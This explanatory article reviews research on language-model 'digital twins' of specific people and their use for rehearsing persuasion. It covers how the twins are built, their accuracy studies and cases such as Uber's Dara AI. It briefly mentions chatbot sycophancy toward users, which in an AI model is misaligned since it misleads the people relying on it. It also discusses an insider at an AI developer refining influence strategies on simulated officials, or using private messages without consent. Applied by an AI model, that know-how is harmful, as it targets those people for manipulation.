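# Simulating specific people and institutions with language models to rehearse influence strategies

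## What is a simulated person, and who already rehearses with one?

A simulated person is a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) set up to answer as a particular person would. The builder gives the model material about the person, anything from a one-paragraph description to an archive of interviews and internal messages, and asks it questions. Social scientists use such simulations in place of survey respondents, and companies try out products on them. Some people also use them to rehearse, trying a message, argument or plan on the simulation before using it on the real target. The target can also be an institution, such as a court or a board.

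The best-known everyday case is at Uber. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that some teams had built a "Dara AI" and practiced their presentations on it, so that slide decks were "beautifully honed" by the time they reached him. The evidence is thin. According to the transcript at The Singju Post, Khosrowshahi heard about the tool from a team member and was refused when he asked to see the code. Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI* describes the tool as a copy of his feedback style and decision patterns, but acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows how the engineers trained it. In *Uber Employees Have Created an AI Clone of Its CEO*, Landymore acknowledged that the story sounds apocryphal and suspected that the bot mostly flatters its users. That suspicion is reasonable because chatbots are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to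 agree with or go easy on whoever is talking to them. A gentle Dara AI would be a poor likeness of Khosrowshahi, who promised on the same podcast that Uber pushes out people who don't perform. Nobody has reported whether the rehearsed presentations went over any better with him.

### Why a language model can answer as someone else

Given some text, a language model calculates the probability of each possible next token, which may be a word or a fragment of one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, write this as a conditional probability, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the chance of the next token given all the tokens before it. After "Can you come", the next word is much more likely to be "home" than "bananas", while after "Can you eat" the reverse is true. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and calculates again, repeating this until it has produced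 a sentence or a whole speech.

The probabilities come from training on a huge quantity of human writing. The people who wrote it disagree with one another, so a model has to use clues about who is writing to predict the text well. For example, a tenant's complaint and the landlord's reply about the same broken boiler may continue very differently. A few lines at the top of the text that identify a speaker, called the persona, therefore shift the probabilities towards what such a speaker would write.

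Argyle and colleagues gave written personas to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. One persona described a young, white, upper-class man who was conservative and a strong Republican. When asked for four words to describe supporters of the Democratic Party, the model with this persona produced "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". With the persona of an old, poor, white woman who was a strong Democrat, it produced "Liberal", "Young", "Female" and "Poor". The researchers changed only the text before the question and did not retrain the model.

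Simulating a named individual works the same way but requires more specific material. If the person is famous, the training text probably already contains their speeches and much of what others wrote about them; if not, the builder has to supply such material. The model estimates what would plausibly come next and draws its output with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A plausible answer is also much easier to produce than a correct one. Argyle and colleagues hired 2,873 people to judge lists of four words like those above, and the judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. A simulated list can pass that test and still look nothing like the list written by the respondent on whom the persona was based.

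### Averages, individuals and bodies

Whether a simulation counts as accurate depends on whether it is meant to match a group's average or its individual members. Suppose 70% of a company's shareholders favour a merger. Simulated shareholders who say yes at random 70% of the time will reproduce that average, but they will agree with the real shareholders they stand for only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A simulation in which everyone says yes will agree with 70% of the individuals but put the average at 100%. The random version is better for a pollster, but neither helps someone preparing to meet one particular shareholder, because neither contains any information about how that shareholder differs from the rest.

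Argyle and colleagues wanted to estimate averages. Their method, "silicon sampling", takes backstories from a representative survey and has the model answer once for each. The estimated vote is P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), where the model supplies P(V | B), the way people with backstory B tend to vote, and the survey supplies P(B), how common that backstory is. Mistakes about individuals can cancel out in this sum, but not when the model simulates only one named person. Argyle and colleagues say their findings do not imply "that the model can simulate a specific individual".

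A group that decides together is even harder to simulate. If a simulation predicts each vote on a nine-judge court correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it will get all nine votes right in about 13% of cases. It will predict the majority correctly more often, because errors in opposite directions offset each other, but in a five-to-four case one wrong guess about a judge in the majority is enough to flip the predicted result. This calculation also assumes that the judges don't influence each other. Members of a board or committee talk, defer, bargain and change their minds, and the chair decides what comes to a vote. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems built to imitate people, makes a similar distinction. It lists models of single chess players and single Supreme Court justices under individuals, and simulated interactions, such as a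 government's response to a disaster, under a separate heading.

### From silicon samples to digital twins

The field is only a few years old. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) created a pool of experimental subjects by varying the surname and title (Mr, Ms or Mx) in a prompt. It then ran four well-known studies on them, altering the details in three because the model might have read the originals. Silicon samples appeared the same year. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) filled a small virtual town, modelled on the game The Sims, with 25 characters, each of whom began as a one-paragraph description. The software around the language model recorded each character's experiences, periodically condensed them into broader conclusions, and made plans from both. The researchers gave one character the wish to throw a Valentine's Day party. Over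 two simulated days, the invitations spread, one character asked another on a date, and guests turned up at the right time.

Those townspeople were fictional, so the researchers could ask only whether their behaviour was believable, not whether it matched that of a real person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then built a simulation of each participant and compared its output with held-out answers, which are real answers they had kept from the model. A simulation of one real person built from data this rich is now usually called a digital twin.

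Much of the growth since then has been in the number of simulated people. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), in which simulated Canadians evaluate their country's AI strategy, mentions earlier work on universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents and on states' diplomatic positions on international events. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers a resource of 500 million personas. The Harvard and MIT project MatrAIx has 8.3 billion, about one for every person alive, according to *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu. These collections describe averages, so even half a billion personas calibrated to household surveys add very little to what anyone knows about one named director.

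### Documented uses

Many of the executive clones in the news are not rehearsal tools. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports that Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, then let the company's more than 1,000 employees talk to it. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) names LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Zoom's Eric Yuan among those with replicas, and reports that executives send them to investor calls and have them chat with new staff about company culture.

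Olteanu and colleagues call the person being imitated the target, the person talking to the simulation the interactor, and whoever builds or runs it the operator. These terms help distinguish Allaire's clone from Khosrowshahi's. Allaire is the target of his own bot and had it built, and it stands in for him with his consent. At Uber, Khosrowshahi is the target, and he is the only party not allowed to look inside the bot. The interactors want something from him, and the bot coaches them. The technology hardly differs, though, so a Circle employee could presumably rehearse a proposal on the Allaire bot before pitching it to him, whatever use he intended for it.

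The American Central Intelligence Agency spent about two years developing a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to a New York Times story that also ran as The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Analysts have long used public information and what spies collect to write profiles that help predict leaders' behaviour, and the chatbot helps with that work. The agency's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, praised the software project as "a fantastic example" of an app that the agency could put into production more cheaply and quickly. The story includes no figure for how often a virtual president answered as the real one later did, and no account of an officer trying out an approach on the chatbot before making it. It therefore shows analysts questioning simulated leaders but not rehearsing with them,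 though rehearsal would be an obvious next step. The agency's interest in publicity may also have influenced the story. Nover, in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*, remarked that the CIA, unusually, wanted the public to know about the tool, and the original article is largely about the agency's efforts to attract technology companies as suppliers.

The boldest claims come from Simile, a start-up in Palo Alto. *The Simulation Company*, the statement that accompanied its $100 million funding round in February 2026, says that leading companies already use Simile to "rehearse earnings calls, model litigation outcomes, and test policy changes". On an earnings call, a listed company's executives take questions from financial analysts, so this is rehearsal against identifiable people with money at stake. The statement names no client for these uses and gives no evidence.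 The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026) reported that by July the company had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. The client work it describes is tamer. The pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile puts its accuracy at 85% to 99%, though The Next Web points out that these are the company's own figures.

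Simile has real research behind it. Its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, led both the virtual-town study and the 1,052-person study, and the second is a published test that compared simulations with the individual people they represented. It covered survey questions, personality, five economic games played for money and five published experiments. Twins built from interviews and survey answers predicted attitudes clearly better than those built from demographic labels, but Park and colleagues found no such gain for choices in the money games, which are if anything closer to a negotiation than an opinion survey is. Nothing in the study resembles an earnings call or a lawsuit. The participants also sat for a two-hour interview about their lives, which a hostile analyst or an opposing party's lawyer is unlikely to do. Other published work is less encouraging, even on the kinds of tasks twins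 are usually tested on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with humans in pre-registered studies and reports five systematic distortions.

The record of Simile's rival Aaru, which simulates crowds from public and licensed data, shows why the kind of test a seller cites matters. Huxiu reports that Aaru redid a complex survey for the consultancy EY in a day and came close to the original results, but predicted the 2024 American election incorrectly. The EY survey's answers already existed, so they could have been in the model's training data and inflated the test result, a problem called leakage. One missed election doesn't prove much, since pollsters miss them too, but an election is a fairer test because its result can't leak before the vote. The industry has no common standard that requires sellers to take such a test.

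### Rehearsal and persuasion

In rehearsal, the user learns from a simulation, while any persuasion happens later, with the real person. Either can occur without the other. A language model can write a persuasive letter without simulating its reader, and a faithful simulation of a stubborn official might teach its user only that no letter will work, which is still useful to know. The Uber teams may have benefited from Dara AI even if it didn't resemble Khosrowshahi, because almost any demanding critic improves a slide deck. Showing that a simulation of a particular person helped would require comparing it with practice against a generic critic.

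The most important case for AI governance is an insider at an AI developer who has access to models, computing power or data that outsiders lack. The insider could try a strategy on thousands of simulated rivals, directors and officials, refining it each time, before any of the real ones heard of it. Would the refined strategy work better on the real people, and would the improvement be greater than an outsider could get with a commercial chatbot?

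## How is a simulation of a particular person built?

The builder collects material about the person, turns it into a persona or a searchable memory, adds a new question, and has the model produce one or more answers. The builder then compares those answers with ones the person gave but the model wasn't shown. Researchers who simulate paid volunteers can make this comparison, but someone rehearsing an approach to a rival company's director usually can't, because the director never filled in a questionnaire.

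### The two-hour interview

Park and colleagues carried out the full procedure in a study of 1,052 Americans. To avoid an interview tailored to their own tests, they took a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project, a series of roughly three-hour interviews with a cross-section of the population, and cut it to two hours. Participants first tell the story of their lives, then answer questions about household bills, work, religion, party loyalty, race and policing, and finally say what they value most.

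Software asked the questions aloud, because human interviewers are hard to keep consistent over a thousand conversations. Each of the 99 scripted questions had a time limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o model decided after every reply whether to move on or, if time remained, improvise a follow-up. Someone who said they were a dentist needed no follow-up, but someone who recalled enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire might be asked about favourite trails. Models tend to overlook things in very long prompts, so GPT-4o received running notes on the participant and the last 5,000 characters of the conversation instead of the whole transcript. The average interview included about 82 follow-ups and about 6,500 words from the participant. In a pilot, simulations built from the software's transcripts predicted survey answers as well as those built from human interviewers' transcripts, although humans conducted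 only ten of the 35 pilot interviews.

The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, along with the personality questionnaire, money games and experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. Their test-retest agreement, which is how often they gave the same answer both times, is a rough ceiling on the accuracy of any simulation.

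In the later of two analyses, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the twin is just a single prompt. It contains an instruction to answer as the person would, the entire transcript, up to four questions with their answer options, and a format for the reply. The twin has no memory of earlier questions unless the builder supplies one. For experiments with several stages, Park and colleagues added a written account of what the twin had already seen and chosen.

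Checking the twin took more care than building it, because the test questions should not repeat what the twin had already been told. GPT-4.1 compared 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions, and the researchers reviewed the matches by hand. They dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions that nearly repeated interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked while the participant was growing up. Keeping those 27 would have raised the interview twins' measured accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without making the twins better at predicting new answers. The researchers took a similar precaution with twins built from survey answers. When such a twin had to predict one answer about extraversion, for example, they removed all the person's answers about extraversion from the prompt.

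### What each kind of material contains

The easiest material to obtain is a handful of demographic facts. Park and colleagues' demographic version uses ideology, party, race, gender and age. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had 34 background variables for each member of a Dutch survey panel, including household composition and income bracket. Anyone can look up some of these facts about a company director, but two directors who share the same facts get the same simulation.

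Park and colleagues also asked participants to write a short paragraph describing themselves, as they might to a stranger. A 20-year-old from New York mentioned liking sports and nature, loving family and having kind friends, which is probably true of many other 20-year-olds. People also leave out what they find embarrassing or too obvious to mention. An official's biography on a ministry website is a similar kind of text, but more heavily edited.

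Survey answers are precise, and they cover subjects that people would not bring up unprompted. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes one purpose-built dataset, Twin-2K-500, for which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions over four surveys. The questions cover personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, well-known biases in judgement and willingness to buy at various prices. Surveys mostly don't record people's reasons, so a voter who opposes a tax because it is too high gives the same answer as one who opposes it because it is too low.

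A two-hour interview supplies reasons, but it answers fewer survey questions than its length suggests. Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 search 200 of the transcripts for the answers to 150 survey questions. It found 10.5% of a person's answers stated outright and 41.4% either stated or implied. The share stated or implied was 70% for facts and behaviour but only 26% for political attitudes and votes. For the money games, which included dividing money with a stranger, the model found some basis for inferring the participant's choice in just 5.5% of cases.

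Many firms already hold years of customer records and repeat surveys. Kinzinger and Hartmann asked whether such data could support twins even though it wasn't collected for that purpose. In place of customer records, they used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed people for 41 years and holds more than 900 answers per respondent from 2023 alone. Their twins of 500 panel members were about as accurate as the purpose-built ones. However, the panel is a richer source than the customer records it stood in for, because its members answer direct questions about their jobs, families and values, while a loyalty-card database mainly shows what somebody bought and when.

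A simulation can be built from a person's own writing, which is plentiful and wasn't written for a researcher. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as individual Facebook users would, both with and without the users' posts. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and neither did supplying more of them. For users with very high or very low scores on a trait, the models often stayed close to the middle of the scale. When the researchers supplied the user's real trait scores instead of posts, GPT-4 turned them into fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So GPT-4 could play a personality when given its description, but had difficulty inferring one from posts. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, two of the four models, are old by now, and a current model might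 infer more from the posts, though not what a user never wrote about.

### Turning the record into an answer

The builder can put the whole record in the prompt or have a model condense it first. A summary takes less compute to process and is easier for a human to inspect, but whoever writes it has to guess which details will matter later. When Kinzinger and Hartmann used all the available questions, a raw history of questions and answers outperformed a narrative summary with each of their three models. Park and colleagues found a smaller loss from summarising. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews, tested on 100 participants, gave a normalised accuracy (accuracy divided by the person's own test-retest agreement) of 0.83, while full transcripts gave 0.85 across the whole sample. Perhaps spoken interviews are more repetitive, so a summary can be much shorter without losing many facts.

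A builder who doesn't have room for everything has to choose what to include. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked questions by normalised Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly people's answers are spread over the options. For a question with K options, where a share pₖ of the answers go to option k, it is −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K. A yes-or-no question that splits people evenly scores 1, and one that 95% of people answer the same way scores about 0.29. The second question is less useful because a person's answer rarely distinguishes them from anyone else. Three-quarters of the ranked questions gave most of the benefit of using them all.

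Unlike this ranking, retrieval takes account of what the builder wants to ask. Software searches the record for passages related to the new question and adds only those to the prompt. Jia and colleagues tried two kinds of search in addition to a written profile of each panel member. Lexical retrieval looks for earlier questions that share words with the new ones. Semantic retrieval converts every question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then scores each earlier question by the cosine of the angle between its vector and that of a new question, a·b / (|a||b|), added up over the batch of new questions. The cosine is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions. Semantic retrieval can connect a question about leave for new fathers with an earlier one about men and childcare, even though they share hardly any words.

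Retrieval helped more clearly than any other design choice in that study, but the gain was small. When GPT-5.4 answered the panel's recurring questions, exact matches rose from 52.1% with the profile alone to 53.1% with semantic retrieval. The study's test method is worth copying because every answer in the persona dates from before 2023 and every test answer from 2023 or later. The simulation therefore has to predict later answers from earlier ones, as it would in a rehearsal.

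Extra reasoning seems to help even less. For their first analysis, with GPT-4o, Park and colleagues had the model write up to 20 notes on each participant as a psychologist, then do the same as a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. For each question, the model picked the most suitable expert, read that expert's notes and reasoned through every answer option before choosing one. With Opus 5.5 they dropped these steps because they made no difference. They compared six combinations of prompt and reasoning effort on 64 participants, and accuracy stayed between 72.3% and 72.4%, even though the highest effort produced about twelve times as much text as the medium setting. Kinzinger and Hartmann likewise found that a thinking mode left accuracy unchanged, although it did improve how well the twins ranked people by their scores on a question. At least on survey questions,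 someone with unlimited computing power would gain little by having each simulation reason for longer.

The builder may also be able to set the sampling temperature, T, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a simulated director is 70% likely to begin a reply with "yes" and 30% likely to begin with "no". At a temperature of 1 those probabilities stay the same, at 0.5 the chance of "yes" rises to about 84%, and near 0 it is practically certain. The share of runs that begin with "yes" therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to the real director.

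Repeated runs can also make a person seem more decided than they are. When Park and colleagues ran the interview twins of 200 participants a second time with identical settings, the twins repeated 96% of their survey answers, while the participants had repeated only 80% after two weeks. If a hundred runs all produce a "yes", the model is consistent, but the real director may still be undecided.

Unlike these choices, fine-tuning alters the model itself, by training it further on chosen examples to change its weights (the numbers that determine its output). Most published work uses data from people other than the one being simulated. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts new participants' choices better than the original model does, and it also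 copes with new tasks. Kinzinger and Hartmann also cite a finding by Centaur's makers that post-training, which turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, makes a model behave less like human subjects.

Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on their participants' interviews, survey answers and choices. Its accuracy on the survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than that of Opus 5.5 without such training. The improvement depends on having other people's answers to the same questions the model must predict. A model meant to predict how directors will respond to a future takeover offer would have no such answers to train on. In the money games, the fine-tuned model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone, which kept its average error low but didn't help tell people apart.

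The obvious way to use a large archive of someone's emails or speeches is to fine-tune a model on it. A single interview provides very little to train on. A model trained on a person's prose may also learn their phrasing more readily than their judgement, so it could sound more like them without predicting their decisions any better.

A builder can also train a model to write the persona. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) starts with a real conversation between a user and an AI assistant. One model writes a description of the user, a second plays the user from that description in a new conversation, and a third compares the two conversations and lists what the description missed. The first model then revises it. One round of revision raised the average fidelity score from 3.41 to 4.93 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.10.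 The researchers then trained a small model to write the improved kind of description without the revision rounds.

A description written from a conversation should help reconstruct that conversation, so those scores don't measure prediction. But Mehri and colleagues also report gains on tasks the description had not covered. Their descriptions separate what the user wanted on one occasion from how the user generally behaves. A simulation of a negotiator would need the same separation, since her demands in one deal may have little bearing on the next, while her habit of rejecting every first offer may carry over.

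Condensing a person into numbers has worked less well. Park and colleagues converted each transcript into a list of 128 numbers and trained a conventional statistical classifier on these lists. It did no better than the same classifier trained on five demographic facts.

### Directors and officials

A politician's public record is long and easy to obtain. It includes speeches, votes, interviews, articles and perhaps decades of news coverage, though staff write many of the speeches. It leaves out private conversations, positions the politician considered and rejected, and the compromises they would have accepted. A company director usually has a thinner record of announcements and conference talks, often checked by lawyers.

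Nearly all of this is strategic speech. A participant in a confidential study has little to gain by hiding a distrust of banks, but a minister who privately doubts a bill will still defend it on television. A simulation built from the minister's public statements should therefore predict her next interview better than her behaviour in a closed meeting, which is usually what someone rehearsing an approach cares about.

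The record also rarely addresses the question at hand. A director may never have spoken about a merger with a particular competitor, so a search of her speeches will return general remarks about mergers that she made to shareholders years ago. The Facebook experiment is closer to this situation than the surveys are, because users didn't write their posts to answer a personality questionnaire. In that experiment, the extra text did not reliably help.

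Private material would fill some of these gaps. Jeremy Allaire gave a simulation his own messages, and an insider with access to a director's messages could do the same with hers without asking. She would have no chance to refuse or to withdraw them, and might never find out. By contrast, the participants in Park and colleagues' study agreed to the use of their interviews and can withdraw them for 25 years. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the study, calls for monitoring and consent because such simulations hold sensitive data and can mimic individuals.

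Above all, a simulation can seldom be checked against the person's real decisions. Legislators' votes and judges' rulings are public, so simulations of them can be tested on decisions too recent to have leaked into the training data. Company boards mostly vote in private, so someone who simulates a director may see only one real outcome, and only after approaching the director. Random guessing would predict a yes-or-no outcome correctly half the time, so one correct prediction is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate.

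## How closely do simulated respondents match the real ones?

In 2024, Park and colleagues reported that simulations built from two-hour interviews were 85% accurate on the General Social Survey. This figure is normalised, meaning that the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as often as the participants themselves repeated those answers two weeks later. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Park and colleagues put the raw figures first. A simulated answer counts as correct only if it is exactly the option the participant chose. The scores cover the 150 questions left after the researchers removed those that nearly repeated the interview.

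| Source of the predicted answer | Raw accuracy | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.44 |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Twin with a short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Twin with five demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
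| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 0.95 |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The right-hand column divides one average by another. Park and colleagues divide person by person before averaging, which can give slightly different values.

Normalised accuracy is a flattering measure, because giving the sample's most common answer to every question would score 0.75. The twins' 0.85 should be compared with that score rather than with zero. In raw terms, the interview twins closed half of the gap between the most common answer and the participants' own consistency (10.1 of 20.2 percentage points), and the twins with both interviews and survey answers closed two-thirds. Demographic facts added about one point and a self-written paragraph added less than half a point, so an official biography alone would probably do little to improve a simulation of a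 director.

In principle, a simulation can match a person's answers more often than the person's own answers match on a retest. Suppose a woman is undecided about a question and would say "yes" on 80% of days. Her answers on two different days will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a simulation that always says "yes" will be right 80% of the time. Normalised accuracy can therefore exceed 1, and a simulation that scores 1 may still have missed something predictable about the person.

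Some of the accuracy also depends on timing. The survey answers in the prompt came from the same round of the study as the answers the twins had to predict. When Park and colleagues scored the twins against answers the participants gave two weeks later, the best-informed twins' accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, while the demographic twins stayed at about 60%. Part of the lost advantage probably came from the participant's mood that day or how they happened to read the questions, and an old record of a director's opinions won't provide that kind of help.

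Twins built from interviews did better on work, family background, religion and well-being, while those built from surveys did better on attitudes. Neither the interviews nor the surveys had to be complete. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A 24-minute interview might not be enough, though, because the remaining fifth came from all parts of a two-hour conversation.

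### Personality and money

Park and colleagues scored five personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, from 1 to 5. They compared simulated and real scores using correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The correlation was 0.73 for demographic twins and 0.86 for twins with interviews and survey answers, while the participants' own two sets of scores correlated at 0.95.

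The demographic twins' high correlation is weak evidence that they match individuals, because the researchers calculated it within each person, across the five traits. If most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, a simulation can score well by reproducing that pattern for everyone. The average error is more informative. Demographic twins missed by 0.65 points, the same as guessing the sample average for every participant. The best-informed twins missed by 0.47 points, so the extra material did help on personality. When participants retook the test, their own answers differed from their earlier ones by 0.30 points.

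Interviews didn't make the twins better at predicting choices about money. Participants played five games, knowing that one would determine a real bonus. In one game, they could put some of their $4 into a shared pot that the researchers would double and divide equally among four players. On a scale from 0 to 1, demographic twins missed the participants' choices by 0.27 on average, interview twins by 0.28, and twins with both interviews and survey answers by 0.29. Guessing the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28. The participants were fairly predictable, since their own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21.

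The twins played more like textbook profit-maximisers than the participants did, and richer material did not reliably change that. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview shows which values people express, but not whether people act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding records of observed behaviour, but haven't tested this in this setting. If they are right, records of a negotiator's past deals might improve a simulation more than hours of the negotiator's conversation.

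### Nineteen new studies

The main sceptical evidence comes from Twin-2K-500, the survey dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues released with *Database Report* (2025). More than half of its questions concern personality. In the first test, twins built from the survey answers had a raw accuracy of 72% and a normalised accuracy of 88%, slightly above Park and colleagues' 85%. However, the test didn't compare them with twins built only from demographic facts.

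*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* makes that comparison. Its 23 authors, nearly all at Columbia University, include four of the dataset's six creators, so the team had no obvious reason to want the twins to fail. The researchers invited the same panel back for 19 sub-studies on subjects such as online privacy, luxury goods, hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The team preregistered all 19, recording its plans before collecting the data. Across the sub-studies it measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone is to share a particular article. Some of the material was unpublished, so it could not have been in the model's training data. Each twin ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the person's whole record, about 128,000 characters, in the prompt.

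The Columbia researchers used two main measures. Their individual-level accuracy gives credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the human's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale)

If a participant answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Under Park and colleagues' exact-match rule, the twin's answer would be wrong.

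The other measure is the correlation between human and twin answers across participants, calculated separately for each outcome. It is high when people who gave higher answers than other people have twins that gave higher answers than other twins. To average the 164 correlations, the researchers converted each r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), took the mean and converted it back to a correlation.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
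|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means missing by about 1.5 points on average. Replacing 14 demographic facts with the full record reduced the average error by roughly a hundredth of a point, which is not statistically significant. Random answers score 0.629, so a seller could truthfully describe a nearly useless simulation as "75% accurate".

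The correlations improved more clearly. To show how this can happen, the Columbia researchers describe two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, missing each by one point. Better-informed twins might answer 3 and 5, which also misses each by one point but puts the two people in the right order. That order helps a user who wants to know which of ten directors is most open to a proposal, but a user preparing for a meeting with a single director needs the actual answer.

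A correlation of 0.197 is low even for putting people in order. If answers follow a bell curve, the twins would rank a random pair of people correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But 0.197 is an average, and the correlation varied widely between questions. On one question about lack of control, it was 0.555 with the full record and 0.105 with demographic facts alone.

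The twins were also poor at estimating averages. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.352 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). A poll of about ten randomly chosen people would have been about as accurate. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, also concluded that synthetic surveys made with digital twins estimate the public mood poorly (Smith, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, September 2026).

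The final version of the Columbia paper, published in Science Advances in September 2026, has the same main results as the preprint but is clearer about which analyses the team planned in advance. The researchers preregistered the correlation and the comparison across subject areas, but added the accuracy measure, the comparisons with less-informed prompts and the analysis of distortions after seeing data.

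### The five distortions

The Columbia researchers call their first distortion insufficient individuation, meaning the twins are too alike. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own (0.252).

They also found stereotyping. Twins with the full record differed from twins with only demographic facts by an average distance of just 0.132. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the journal's press release, gives the example of a twin that answers like an average woman instead of the individual woman it represents.

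These distances probably make both distortions look somewhat worse than they are. Answers from the same model share its tendencies, while human answers vary unpredictably from day to day. A good forecaster who is unsure about someone will also guess near the middle, so even the best possible twins would vary less than people do. But full and demographic twins are almost equally accurate, which supports the same conclusion as the distances and isn't affected by these problems.

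The twins showed representation bias, with higher accuracy for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Company directors and senior officials are mostly educated and well off, so this bias might make them slightly easier to simulate than the average person, though a committed partisan would be harder. Pew also found worse estimates for Republicans and Black adults. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) adds that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

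The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins believed more strongly than their human counterparts that people are fair and trustworthy. They were also more willing to accept hiring by algorithm and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. If twins of regulators lean the same way, someone at an AI developer who rehearses with them will find them easier to persuade than the regulators themselves.

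Finally, the twins were hyper-rational, which here includes knowing too much. In a sub-study of fees and surcharges, they tended to have perfect knowledge where the humans didn't. In an unpublished experiment, they also failed to show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing. They showed it strongly in a classic published experiment, probably because their training data included the result. Rehearsing with a simulated official who has apparently read everything and shows only well-known biases is poor preparation for meeting a real, busy one.

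Correlations also varied by subject. They were higher for questions about cognitive skills, personality, conflict and people's interactions with technology, and lower for questions about politics and those with a socially desirable answer, which the twins seemed more inclined than people to give. Much of an official's work involves politics and giving socially desirable answers.

A user can't easily correct for all this by intuition. The Columbia researchers asked 68 experts, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both humans and twins. The 95% confidence intervals around their predictions contained the actual effect for humans in all five experiments, but for twins in only two.

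### Why the two studies leave such different impressions

The two teams calculated correlation differently. Park and colleagues' main correlations run across questions within one person, while the Columbia team's run across people within one question. Suppose most people strongly support one policy, are lukewarm about another and hate a third. A simulation that gives everybody these same answers will correlate well with most individuals, but it can't show who supports a policy more than someone else does. High within-person correlations may therefore come mostly from predicting what people in general think. The Columbia researchers defend their version by arguing that social scientists usually want to know who is more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product.

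The choice of measure can't explain all of the difference between the two studies. In Park and colleagues' study, replacing demographic facts with interviews and survey answers raised exact matches by 12.4 percentage points. In the Columbia study, replacing them with 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.2 points. Park and colleagues also estimated latent correlations, which treat each choice among ordered options as a rough reading of an underlying continuous attitude. Their best-informed twins reached 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the participants' own retest. A latent correlation isn't directly comparable with an ordinary one, but the gap between 0.64 and the Columbia study's 0.197 is too large to attribute to the formula.

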